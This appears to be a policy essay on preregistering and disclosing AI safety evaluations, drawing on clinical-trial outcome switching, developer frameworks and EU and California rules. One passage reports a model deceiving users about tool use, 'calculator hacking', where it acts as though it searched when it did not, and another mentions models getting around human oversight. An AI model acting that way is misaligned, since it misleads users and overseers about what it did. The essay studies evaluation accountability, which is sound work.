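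The strongest objection comes from Anthropic, which tried something similar and gave it up. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped relying on prespecified evaluations and decided instead to make an affirmative case, an argument from all the available evidence that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic said that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for prior board approval to be practical.

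The same revision relaxed a trigger that had come to look too strict. Anthropic had originally planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to replicate itself and survive without human help. By October 2024 it no longer thought this level justified the stronger safeguards, so it made reaching it a prompt for further tests instead. It also dropped a rule that fixed the computing power for elicitation at 1%, on the grounds that specific methods go out of date. In its current policy, Anthropic still says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It concedes that this flexibility has a drawback, because developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment.

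Those reasons are persuasive against a list of tests meant to last for years. They are weaker against a plan that a safety team writes for one model a few weeks before testing it. Evaluation methods may change a great deal between model generations, but a team about to start testing generally knows which tests it intends to run.

A plan can also be changed after it is registered. Trial registries let researchers amend their entries, and McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer change a preregistered interpretation as long as it discloses the change. Anthropic already does this for its policy as a whole. In July 2026 it revised its threshold for AI that automates research, explaining that the threshold had been hard to define in practice. Under the new wording, a steady or slowing pace of AI progress doesn't cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without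 AI's help. Some readers will find this too lenient, but they can see what changed, when, and why.

A team that registers a plan can still follow up surprises by running any further tests and labelling them exploratory. If an unplanned test reveals a dangerous ability, readers should give the result full weight, since one clear success is enough to show that the ability exists. They should give less weight to a reassuring result from an unplanned test, because they cannot tell how many other unplanned tests gave worrying results. Elicitation methods have to change as the team learns what works, but a plan can still set a minimum amount of effort and specify which results would lead to stronger safeguards.

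An affirmative case needs this discipline too. A team that builds its argument after seeing the scores can emphasize the reassuring ones and explain away the rest, much as the imaginary developer did with its ten tests. Writing down beforehand which results would defeat the argument could remove most of that opportunity to choose among scores while keeping the flexibility that Anthropic wants.

A developer could still amend a registered plan so often that it no longer constrains what the developer does. Amendments do little harm if they are made before anyone has seen the relevant results. Later ones may be honest, but readers have to judge them on their merits, as if there had been no plan. A useful record therefore has to show both when the developer first saw the results and when it changed the plan.

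### Preregistered AI evaluations in 2026

Researchers have preregistered several evaluations related to AI safety, so preregistration is possible in this field. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) studied how test conditions, including the software wrapped around a model, affect the model's measured safety. The researchers ran small exploratory tests, with 50 cases per condition, before registering their main hypotheses. These tests shaped the hypotheses, as the researchers disclosed, so the later results were less surprising than the registration alone would suggest.

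*IatroBench* (2026), which measures how language models leave out medical information, includes a table comparing the registered tests with those the researchers ran. The researchers planned to give the models a bare question, but added a generic instruction telling the model to be a helpful assistant. They also planned a second, structured scoring of every response in the main run, but completed it for only 245 of 3,600. They had promised to check these scores against physicians' judgements and revise the scoring instructions if agreement was too low. The table lists that check as not run because only seven of the responses the physicians reviewed had structured scores. Without the registered plan, a reader would have had no reason to suspect that a check was missing. The table is very close to a public record of a skipped evaluation, but it omits who decided to skip the check and when.

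*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed example from a developer. In it, OpenAI researchers forecast how often a new model would misbehave after its public release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. On March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking, they registered forecasts for 20 types of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about the use of a tool, along with a scoring rule and a measurement period from seven to 21 days after release.

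The team's primary hypothesis was that its forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. A secondary hypothesis was that they would be more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. On April 20, after the release, the team improved its simulation and registered new forecasts. It reports that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After seeing them, the team found and corrected two errors in the figures it was comparing its forecasts with, both of which had made its method look better than it was.

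The table gives the p-value at each stage. The p-value is roughly the chance of a result at least this favourable if the new method were no better than the alternative. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Stage | Compared with assuming no change | Compared with existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20, before the team saw outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
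| After corrections, with outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

If Williams and colleagues had published only the middle row, their method would have looked clearly better than OpenAI's existing tests. With all three rows, a strict reader can judge the method by the March forecasts, which beat neither alternative convincingly. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made their corrections after seeing the outcomes. The registration also shows which comparison was supposed to matter most. The abstract mentions the win over existing tests but not the failure of the primary hypothesis, which the main text reports plainly.

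The forecasts were still informative. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Because the forecast was already on record, nobody could later claim that this rate had been expected.

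Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for when its staff first looked at the data, since the company holds all of it. The registered hypotheses also concern only how accurate the forecasts would be and whether new kinds of misbehaviour would appear. None of them included a rate of misbehaviour at which OpenAI would have delayed GPT-5.4, so the company could have met every commitment in the plan and released the model regardless of the forecasts.

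## Changing the plan after it was registered

Once a plan is on record, anyone can compare it with the final report. Researchers who have done this for clinical trials typically find that about a third of trials changed their primary outcome, and that very few of the articles mentioned the change. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those planned, or ranking them differently, without saying so. Readers can use a registered plan to catch this, but only if the plan is specific and they look up the original version.

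### Five ways to switch an outcome

In a hypothetical trial of a new migraine drug, the researchers register three primary outcomes and one secondary outcome, and plan to measure all four in the third month of treatment. The drug helps for a few weeks, then its effect wears off. The table compares the registry entry with the published article.

| Outcome | In the registry | In the article | Form of switching |
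|---|---|---|---|
| Days with migraine | Primary, third month | Primary, first month | Measured at another time |
| Days off work | Primary | Missing | Omitted |
| Average pain | Primary | Secondary | Demoted |
| Painkillers taken | Secondary | Primary | Promoted |
| Quality of sleep | Missing | Primary | Added |

Someone who read only the article would see a drug that succeeded on all three primary outcomes, and every number could be correct. The registry entry shows that only one of the three was a primary outcome in the plan, and that the researchers had meant to measure it two months later than the article reports.

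Most studies of outcome switching count these five forms. Prieto and colleagues list subtler changes that keep the outcome's name the same, such as using a different questionnaire or reporting the share of patients who improved instead of the average improvement. For example, the migraine researchers could keep "days with migraine, third month" as their primary outcome but decide, after seeing the data, to count only headaches that lasted more than four hours.

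### How often trials switch

Before public registries existed, outsiders could rarely see a trial's plan, but the ethics committees that approved trials kept copies. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols of trials approved by committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, Denmark, in 1994 and 1995 with the articles that followed. Of 102 published trials, 82 named a primary outcome in the protocol or the article, and in 51 of those the primary outcomes differed between the two. The most common changes were demoting a primary outcome, in 26 trials, and omitting one, in 20. None of the articles reported a change.

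Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had omitted any outcomes from their articles. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, but the documents showed that all 42 had. This suggests that asking people afterwards what they omitted is a poor substitute for a written plan.

Public registries let researchers make similar comparisons without special access. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies that did this. In the median study, 31% of trials had a changed primary outcome. The middle half of the studies fell between 17% and 45%, and the full range ran from 0% in a study of 66 trials to 100% in a study of one trial. The review included a 2009 study by Mathieu and colleagues of trials on heart, joint and digestive diseases published in prominent journals.

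Four later studies covered other groups of trials. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a random sample of trials from all fields of medicine, published between 2011 and 2015. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) covers trials at German university medical centres and uses the whole edit history of each registry entry. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) covers drug trials from the first part of the pandemic. The most recent sample, in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (Shang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), comes from 12 journals on digestive and liver disease.

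| Study | Plan compared with the article | Trials with a changed primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Protocol held by an ethics committee | 51 (62%) |
| Mathieu and colleagues | Registry entry | 46 (31%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Original registry entry | 130 (33%) |
| Holst and colleagues | Every version of the registry entry | 161 (55%) |
| Kapp and colleagues | Last registry entry before the trial began | 104 (49%) |
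| Shang and colleagues | First registry entry | 76 (27%) |

The percentages differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Holst and colleagues included small changes, such as an added detail about how to take a measurement. If they had counted only additions, omissions, promotions and demotions, their figure would have been 23%. Chan and colleagues worked from full protocols, which usually contain more detail than a registry entry. The lower figures in most later studies therefore don't prove that registration reduced switching.

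It also matters which version of a registry entry a reader checks, because researchers can edit their entries. In 14% of the trials that Holst and colleagues sampled, the researchers had changed the primary outcome in the registry after the trial started, and the latest entry matched the article, so a reader who checked only that entry would have missed the change. In 8% of the full set of 1,746 trials, the primary outcome was edited after the article came out.

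Researchers who register late can hide a switch completely by entering whichever outcome worked. This may be why Jones and colleagues found a higher median, 41%, among studies that used only plans registered before the trial began. But Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints*, found less switching in cancer drug trials registered on time (14%) than in those registered late (24%), although the difference could be due to chance.

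### What the counts show about motive

A mismatch between plan and article shows that something changed, but not why. Chan and colleagues found little sign that researchers made changes mainly to replace non-significant results with significant ones. Of the 51 trials, 16 had changes that favoured significant results, 14 had changes that favoured non-significant ones, and 11 had changes in both directions. The other 10 had too little data to tell.

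Some changes had innocent explanations. In four trials where an outcome seemed to have become primary, for instance, the protocol had not named a primary outcome. But some researchers admitted to selecting results. Of the 23 teams that explained why they had left out results about a treatment's benefits, seven said the results had not been statistically significant.

The split in Mathieu and colleagues' sample was much more lopsided. According to Prieto and colleagues, 19 of the 23 changes with a clear direction favoured significant results. If changes were equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. However, the direction was clear in only half of the 46 trials, because omitted results often can't be looked up. Across eight studies reviewed by Jones and colleagues, the median share of changes favouring significant results was 50%, which they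 thought was probably an underestimate for the same reason.

Shang and colleagues counted 32 such changes among the 56 trials that registered on time and then changed their primary outcome. However, they seem to have assumed that omitted outcomes were non-significant on the grounds that researchers tend to leave such results out, which is part of what the count was meant to test.

Chen and colleagues instead asked whether trials that changed their primary outcome reported larger benefits. They expressed each result as an odds ratio, which is below 1 when the treatment does better than the alternative and falls as the benefit grows. On average, the odds ratios in trials that changed their primary outcome were 0.84 times those in trials that did not, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 16% larger effect. If a typical trial that kept its outcome had an odds ratio of 0.80, a typical trial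 that changed it would have one of about 0.67.

We would expect this if researchers switched to outcomes that looked better. But Chen and colleagues compared different trials, not the planned and published results of the same trial, so the trials that switched may have differed in other ways. The gap also nearly disappeared, with a ratio of 0.96, when they left out trials with more than two groups of patients. They did not know why the researchers had made the changes.

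Commercial interests do not seem to be the main cause of switching. Of the nine studies in the 2015 review that looked at funding, eight found no clear link with switching and one found less switching in industry-funded trials. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado also found less switching in company-funded cancer trials. They suggest that companies may plan their trials better, but may also leave more of their unfavourable trials unpublished.

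The evidence on disclosure is much clearer, and it shows that researchers rarely told readers about a change, whatever their motives. Of the 161 German trials with a change, two reported it in the article. Of the 104 COVID-19 trials that switched, 16 reported it, with Kapp and colleagues counting any mention of the change as disclosure.

### Legitimate changes

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. They may find that they can't take a measurement as intended, or another trial may answer their question first. Scientists' views of what to measure can also change while a trial is running. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* gives COVID-19 and several other diseases as examples.

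In *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, Evans (2007) distinguishes these changes from cherry-picking by whether the decision is independent of the trial's own results. He suggests asking where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed results from the trial, and who is making the decision. He considers the last question the most important. The people who decide should not know the results, and even a doctor's impression that patients on the new drug are doing well could influence the choice. If everyone running the trial has seen some data, he recommends bringing in an outside committee that hasn't.

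Many medical journals endorse the CONSORT reporting guideline. Under its 2025 version, authors should report important changes made after a trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, and give the reason. The accompanying guidance, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), states that authors should also report when they made each change. A change made before anyone knows which patients received which treatment carries less risk of bias than one made afterwards.

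One of their examples of good reporting comes from CAPRICORN, a trial of a heart drug in patients who had had a heart attack. The primary outcome was death from any cause. During the trial, a monitoring board noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial would be too small to give a reliable answer. The steering committee then added a second primary outcome, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart problems. As *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* explains, the committee also lowered the p-value required for the original outcome from 0.05 to 0.005, so that having two primary outcomes would not make the drug more likely to appear effective by chance.

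The board had looked at deaths without separating the two treatment groups, which makes the change easier to defend. Some doubt remains because, as Evans points out, even combined figures can give some indication of how well a treatment is working. The published article explained what had happened, so readers could judge the change for themselves.

Researchers can also plan for changes. In January 2018, the registry entry for ISCHEMIA, a seven-year heart trial, was updated with a broader primary outcome, 11 months before the trial was expected to end. The original outcome covered deaths from heart disease and non-fatal heart attacks, and the new one added three events, including hospital admission for heart failure. This looked like a late switch, but a month later ClinicalTrials.gov published the full 2012 protocol, which already allowed an independent panel to change the primary outcome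 if its events proved rarer than expected. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* still criticised the decision, arguing that a longer follow-up would have kept the original question.

### Vague plans

Comparing an article with its registered plan can't reveal a switch if the plan wasn't specific. Evans gives the example of a trial that names "CD4 count", a measure of certain immune cells, as its outcome after 24 weeks of treatment. This could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, whether the count doubled, or whether it rose by at least 50 cells. The researchers could calculate all four and publish the best, and the article would still match the registry.

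Entries in clinical trial registries are often vague. Viergever, Karam and colleagues (2014), in *The Quality of Registration of Clinical Trials*, found that 38% of the primary outcomes registered in 2008 and 2009 were specific measures with a meaningful time frame. By 2012 the figure had risen to 58%. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports that in 55 of 413 trials, the registered outcomes were too vague to compare with the published article.

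Researchers who measure switching usually have to leave out trials whose registered outcomes are too vague to check. Chen and colleagues excluded 74 of 559 trials for this reason, and another 92 because they were registered after they had ended. A team that registers only "heart health" and later switches will therefore usually go uncounted, while a careful team that registers an exact measurement and changes it for a good reason will be counted. Ranking researchers, or AI developers, by how often they departed from their plans would favor those with the vaguest plans.

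CONSORT's remedy is to have authors define each outcome fully. They should state what they measured, how they turned the measurements into a result for each patient, how they combined the patients' results, and which time point they used. In a depression trial, the outcome could be the share of patients whose total score on a named questionnaire fell by at least half between the start of treatment and week eight. Readers could then see any change to the questionnaire, the required fall or the week.

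### A pass mark that moves

The medical evidence supports the third premise, as long as the plan is specific and its original version remains available. But registration does not stop people from switching outcomes. Between 27% and 55% of trials in the later samples changed their primary outcome despite the journals' 2005 rule.

Suppose that on March 2 an AI developer publishes a plan to test whether its new model can carry out cyberattacks. The model passes, and needs no extra safeguards, if it solves fewer than 12 of 40 hacking tasks. In the first run, on March 9, it solves 14. Two days later the team decides that the limit of 12 was too strict, since skilled professionals solve about 25, and raises it to 16. The system card, published in May, reports that the model solved 14 of 40 tasks and passed because its score was below 16.

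A reader who looks up the March plan will see that the model failed the original test, but without the plan there is no reason to suspect that the pass mark was ever anything but 16. Even with the plan, the change is easy to miss because it isn't one of the five standard forms of switching. The developer ran the planned test at the planned time and reported it as its main result, so someone who checked only whether each planned evaluation had taken place would find nothing wrong.

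The new pass mark might still be the better one, but the change is hard to defend by Evans's three questions. The figure for professionals may have come from outside the test, but the team had seen the model's score and made the decision itself. The team probably would not have reconsidered the mark if the model had solved eight tasks.

The developer could also have produced a pass without changing the threshold of 12. It could have declared four of the solved tasks faulty and replaced them with tasks that the model failed, lowering the score to ten. If it had given the model ten attempts at each task and counted any success, it could have reported the average score across attempts instead, which might be only six. It could also have tested an earlier version of the model. Readers can detect such changes only if the plan defines the evaluation as fully as researchers following CONSORT are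 expected to define an outcome.

| Part of the definition | In a depression trial | In the hacking evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Total score on a named questionnaire | Success on 40 listed tasks, with stated tools and time limits |
| Individual result | Change since the start of treatment | A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds |
| Combined result | Share of patients whose score falls by at least half | Number of tasks solved, with a pass below 12 |
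| Time | Week eight | The finished model, before the developer adds safeguards |

The plan should also say what the developer will do if the model fails. Otherwise, the developer could keep the pass mark at 12 but drop the consequence without saying so. If the team later amends the plan, it should record the dates of the first run and the amendment, and whether the person who approved the amendment had seen any scores.

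Faulty tasks are a real problem in AI evaluations, and they need their own rule because a team often discovers them by reading what the model did, after seeing the score. If the team looks for faults only among the tasks that the model solved, its corrections can only lower the score. A fairer rule would be for someone who doesn't know the results to check all 40 tasks, and for the system card to give the score with and without the faulty ones.

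Running the test again would not justify the new pass mark, because a team that has watched its model solve 14 tasks can predict that it will probably stay below 16 on a fresh set of similar difficulty. Evans suggests that a very large trial could use its early data to choose an outcome and then test that outcome only on later data, which works when the early result may have been luck. Here, the developer would do better to ask outside experts who haven't seen the score how many solved tasks would indicate a real danger, and to report the result against both the old mark and the new one.

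## Skipping an evaluation

After a developer moves a pass mark, a careful reader can still compare the published score with the plan. A dropped test leaves no score to compare, and often no sign that anyone meant to produce one. The fourth premise of the case for recording is that developers can write such decisions down in a useful form. It is easy to record that a test did not happen, but harder to give a reason that outsiders can check.

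### Reasons for leaving out a test

A developer might give any of five reasons for skipping an evaluation, and each calls for different evidence.

| Reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model resembles an earlier one | Both models' scores on the same quick tests, and a list of what changed between them |
| The model is not at the frontier | Its scores on skills relevant to the danger, compared with a level known to be safe |
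| Time ran out | The dates when the model was ready, when testing could have begun, and when the company fixed the release date |
| The test is saturated | Earlier models' scores close to the maximum, and the result of a harder test |
| No outside tester was available | The dates of each request, the access offered, and the replies |

In the invented release described earlier, the head of testing dropped the hacking evaluation because the previous model had scored poorly. That would be a good reason only if the new model were no better at hacking, which a short automated test could have checked. Small differences between models also add up over several releases. If each of five successive models scores two points higher than the one before, and the developer compares each only with its predecessor, no single increase will look large, but the fifth model will score ten points higher than the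 last one that anyone fully tested.

A model that is not at the frontier may still be dangerous. A capability threshold is a level of ability, not a rank, so once the best models are well past it, second-rank models may be past it too. A model can also be mediocre overall but unusually good at chemistry.

Developers are largely responsible for a lack of time because they choose the release date. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A company that allows only ten days has in effect already decided to skip the longer tests, so the useful log entry is the one that shows who set the release date.

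A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. That is a fair reason to retire a test meant for ranking models. But developers use many safety tests to rule out a danger, and a near-perfect score on weapons questions doesn't do that. Dropping such a test removes a worrying result from the report. The developer then needs a harder test, unless it has already applied the safeguards it would need if the model had crossed the danger threshold, in which case the result would change little. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) recommends that designers specify the score at which a test counts as saturated. A developer that had done so could not wait until after an alarming result to call the test saturated.

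### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Giving a public reason was better than silence because people could dispute it. But the reason only explained why OpenAI hadn't published a report, and left open which tests it had run. The company might have tested GPT-4.1 thoroughly and seen no need to write up the results, or it might have relied on what it knew about its other models. "Frontier" was also OpenAI's own classification, so the company both set the rule and decided whether the model fell under it.

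Google reported late on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released an experimental version on March 25, 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on April 16, 22 days later. The company left its dangerous-capability results to a separate report that was "coming soon", and planned a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available.

For those three weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had skipped the tests, had not finished them, or had finished them but not written them up. A reader should estimate the danger quite differently in each case, as the earlier calculation about silence showed. Google could have made clear which was true by publishing one dated sentence on the day of release, stating which tests were complete and when the results would appear.

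The EU Code, published that July, now limits such delays for its signatories. They must normally give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. They can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office thinks they are acting in good faith and they immediately send an interim report with their reasons for going ahead. Google took 16 business days to release its public card and provided no interim version.

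The case also shows that the name of a release stage can affect when a report is due. In a footnote to a later version of the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google DeepMind explained that it had renamed the model previously called "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)" and now used "Preview" for a version from May 6, to make the two easier to tell apart. Google had tied its detailed report to general availability, whose date it controls, and people were using the model well before then. A deadline that runs from the day outsiders first get access would be harder to postpone.

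### Relying on a more capable model's results

Some of Google DeepMind's later model cards explain why a model did not get its own dangerous-capability assessment. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the company's tests of Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached any of the critical capability levels in its safety framework, and argues that Flash is less capable than Pro.

Google DeepMind's 2026 *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* relies on an evaluation of another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, for the most serious risks of the speech model Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. Deep Think is a mode that gives the model longer to reason. The company reasoned that Gemini 3.1 Pro was its most generally capable model at the time and that its assessments had shown Live Translate to be less capable. A version of the card dated August 26, 2026, extends the argument to two transcription models and cites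 tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash instead (Google DeepMind, 2026).

These entries are much more useful than the explanation for GPT-4.1. They name the models the company did test, so a reader can look up the results and argue about whether they carry over. The company's argument is also plausible, since a transcription model is unlikely to know more about pathogens than the company's strongest general model.

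Skipping an evaluation because another model is more capable is less convincing when the danger depends on a model's form rather than its knowledge. A system that speaks fluently in real time might be better at deceiving people over the telephone than a text model with higher scores on science questions. A reader would want to see both models' scores on a test of persuasion or impersonation, since general capability does not settle which is more dangerous. The developer also has to keep checking the comparison. Google DeepMind did not test Gemini 3 Flash separately because a larger model was more capable, but by August 2026 it was treating another Flash model, 3.7, as one of its two most capable and testing it directly.

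### Anthropic's account of its own shortfalls

The fullest disclosure of this kind came in October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four instances in which it had fallen short of the letter of the policy. Two of them, a late round of evaluations and some missing elicitation techniques, appeared earlier as examples of how hard it is to tell a choice from an oversight. The other two concern what the tests measured.

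| What the policy asked for | What happened | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations every three months | The latest round finished three days late | It extended the interval to six months |
| Specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Staff used different tasks | It removed the ambiguity from the policy |
| Evaluations that draw out the model's full ability | Some lacked basic elicitation techniques | It began tracking such gaps systematically |
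| A sixfold safety buffer | Tests in one domain were not designed to establish it | It described the difficulty in the new policy |

The autonomy evaluation tested whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic replaced the tasks named in the policy with others that it considered a stronger test of the same ability. The old policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first, and Anthropic had not made one. If the new tasks were better, the substitution improved safety, but it is still worth recording because a developer that wanted an easier test could describe its choice in the same words.

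One of the missing elicitation techniques was best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and evaluators count only the best one. Without it, a test can easily miss an ability that the model shows only occasionally. Anthropic judged that there was a low risk it had substantially underestimated its models, and said that an internal report described the limitations.

The safety buffer was meant to ensure that tests gave warning while a dangerous model was still a sixfold increase in scale away, leaving time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic said that its techniques could not yet predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but conceded that it might need quantitative predictions later. This is the most informative of the four explanations because it includes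 the assumption on which the reassurance depends. If a new model's abilities had jumped suddenly, readers would have known that the reassurance no longer held.

The account is useful mainly because Anthropic had a written rule to measure itself against. Readers can see that the delay was three days on a three-month interval and judge how much that matters. Outsiders could hardly have discovered what Anthropic disclosed about the autonomy tasks, because it depended on how to read an ambiguous clause. Each entry also includes a reason and a response, so people can check later whether Anthropic did what it said.

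Anthropic did not name any model, identify the "one domain", or say how many evaluations lacked elicitation techniques, who made each decision, or when. It concluded that all four instances posed minimal risk but did not publish the evidence, such as a comparison of scores with and without the missing techniques. It also wrote the account after the events, while it was introducing a more flexible policy and had a reason to present the old one as too rigid. Three of its four responses changed or clarified the rules, and only the fourth, tracking elicitation gaps, changed how staff ran the tests. The old rules may well have been bad, but readers would need the missing details to decide.

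### Omissions that developers must justify

The EU Code now requires signatories to justify two kinds of omission in their Model Reports. One concerns models that resemble others. Under the rules that Samwald and colleagues drew up, a signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular risk, and must explain in the report how it meets the criteria. The main ones are:

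- The reference model went through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report, or it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025.
- The signatory knows the reference model well enough to make the comparison, and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.
- The new model creates no materially different way for the harm to come about.
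- On relevant quick benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in the models' design, abilities or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

The signatory must also allow a wide enough margin for measurement error. A signatory that meets these conditions does not need outside evaluators. If the new model qualifies for every risk identified, the signatory also does not have to update the Model Report every six months or, as the Future of Life Institute notes, publish a summary of it.

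These criteria let the AI Office check a claim of similarity that would otherwise be vague. Because the comparison covers one risk at a time, a speech model could meet the criteria for biological weapons risk and still need its own assessment for manipulation. Requiring a newer reference model to have been through the full process also limits the gradual drift described above, in which each model is compared only with the last.

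The exception for older models is weaker. OpenAI could in principle use GPT-4.1 as a reference model because it was released three months before the Code, even though OpenAI never published a system card for it. The exception matters less as time passes, because the new model must be no more capable than the reference model. If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

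The Code also requires a justification when no independent external evaluator took part. A signatory whose model does not qualify as similarly safe must show that it looked early and failed to find anyone qualified, for example by keeping a public call open for 20 business days. It must then count the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This rule is valuable because it makes the omission affect the decision. On a literal reading, though, the Model Report needs this justification only if no outside evaluator took part at all. A developer that hired one for biology might not have to explain in the report why it had none for hacking.

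For other tests, the Code requires developers to report what they did. The Model Report must contain all results relevant to the main risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This makes it hard to hide a bad result from the AI Office without breaking the rules. But nothing in the list requires a signatory to name a test it planned and then dropped. The closest requirement is a review, at least once a year, in which the signatory must record any failures to follow its own safety framework and the reasons for them. A dropped test will appear there only if the framework required it.

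California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires less detail but makes it public. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million releases one, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. If the developer redacts anything, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It doesn't have to mention an assessment it skipped, so readers of the report can't see that one is missing.

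SB 53 defines "frontier model", so developers do not decide what counts as one. But OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot tell whether the law would have covered it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules, adopts these legal definitions. It applies to covered models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. Before release, each covered model goes through automated evaluations with performance levels fixed beforehand. The framework does not name the evaluations, so readers cannot use it to tell which ones a particular report omits.

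OpenAI is more specific about whole areas that it tests lightly or not at all before release. It says harmful manipulation, such as election interference, may be better handled by monitoring how people use a model than by testing the model beforehand. It also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and gives priority to biology. Both are decisions not to test, stated openly and with a reason. The position on manipulation is hard to reconcile with the EU Code, which lists manipulation among four risks that every signatory must analyse and includes model evaluations in that analysis.

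In other places, OpenAI's wording is less strict than the Code's. OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside evaluators, whereas the Code requires them unless an exception applies. The Code lets a developer skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, while OpenAI's version refers only to capabilities that have not "materially" changed. A model that had gained access to new tools might therefore need an update under the Code but not under OpenAI's version. However, OpenAI also commits to updating a report if its basis for accepting the risks has been seriously undermined.

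### Tests run and tests expected

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for reporting evaluations, but it is difficult to capture a test that did not happen. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for anyone publishing an evaluation of an AI system. Its questions cover which aspects of the system the evaluators excluded, whether they had the resources for everything they had planned, and whether the timeline allowed comprehensive testing. A truthful answer to the last question would reveal if time had run out. But the checklist has no question about which tests the evaluators ran and left out of the report, or which planned tests they abandoned.

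Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025, giving each topic 0, 1 or 2 points for how thoroughly the report covered it. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources, where a reader would look for signs of a shortened test. Just seven of the 20 reports covered access and resources at all. A report could earn full marks for the topic of review even if there had been no review, as long as the evaluators disclosed this and explained why. A log of skipped evaluations could be scored in the same way, with developers losing credit only for gaps they didn't explain.

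Reuel and colleagues built a public database of published benchmark results that shows what information is missing from each. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a model's score on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers supplied none.

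The database starts from published results, so it can show that a score lacks a detail but not that a whole test is missing. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers' inconsistent choice of evaluations leaves "gaps that are extremely difficult to define". In an accompanying checklist, they ask evaluators to register a plan, including what they will report. The database, by design, excludes decisions made before or during a test and refers readers to preregistration systems for those. Researchers have preregistered several AI evaluations, but the database's field for a link to a registered plan was empty for every benchmark, so its readers have no plans to compare with the results.

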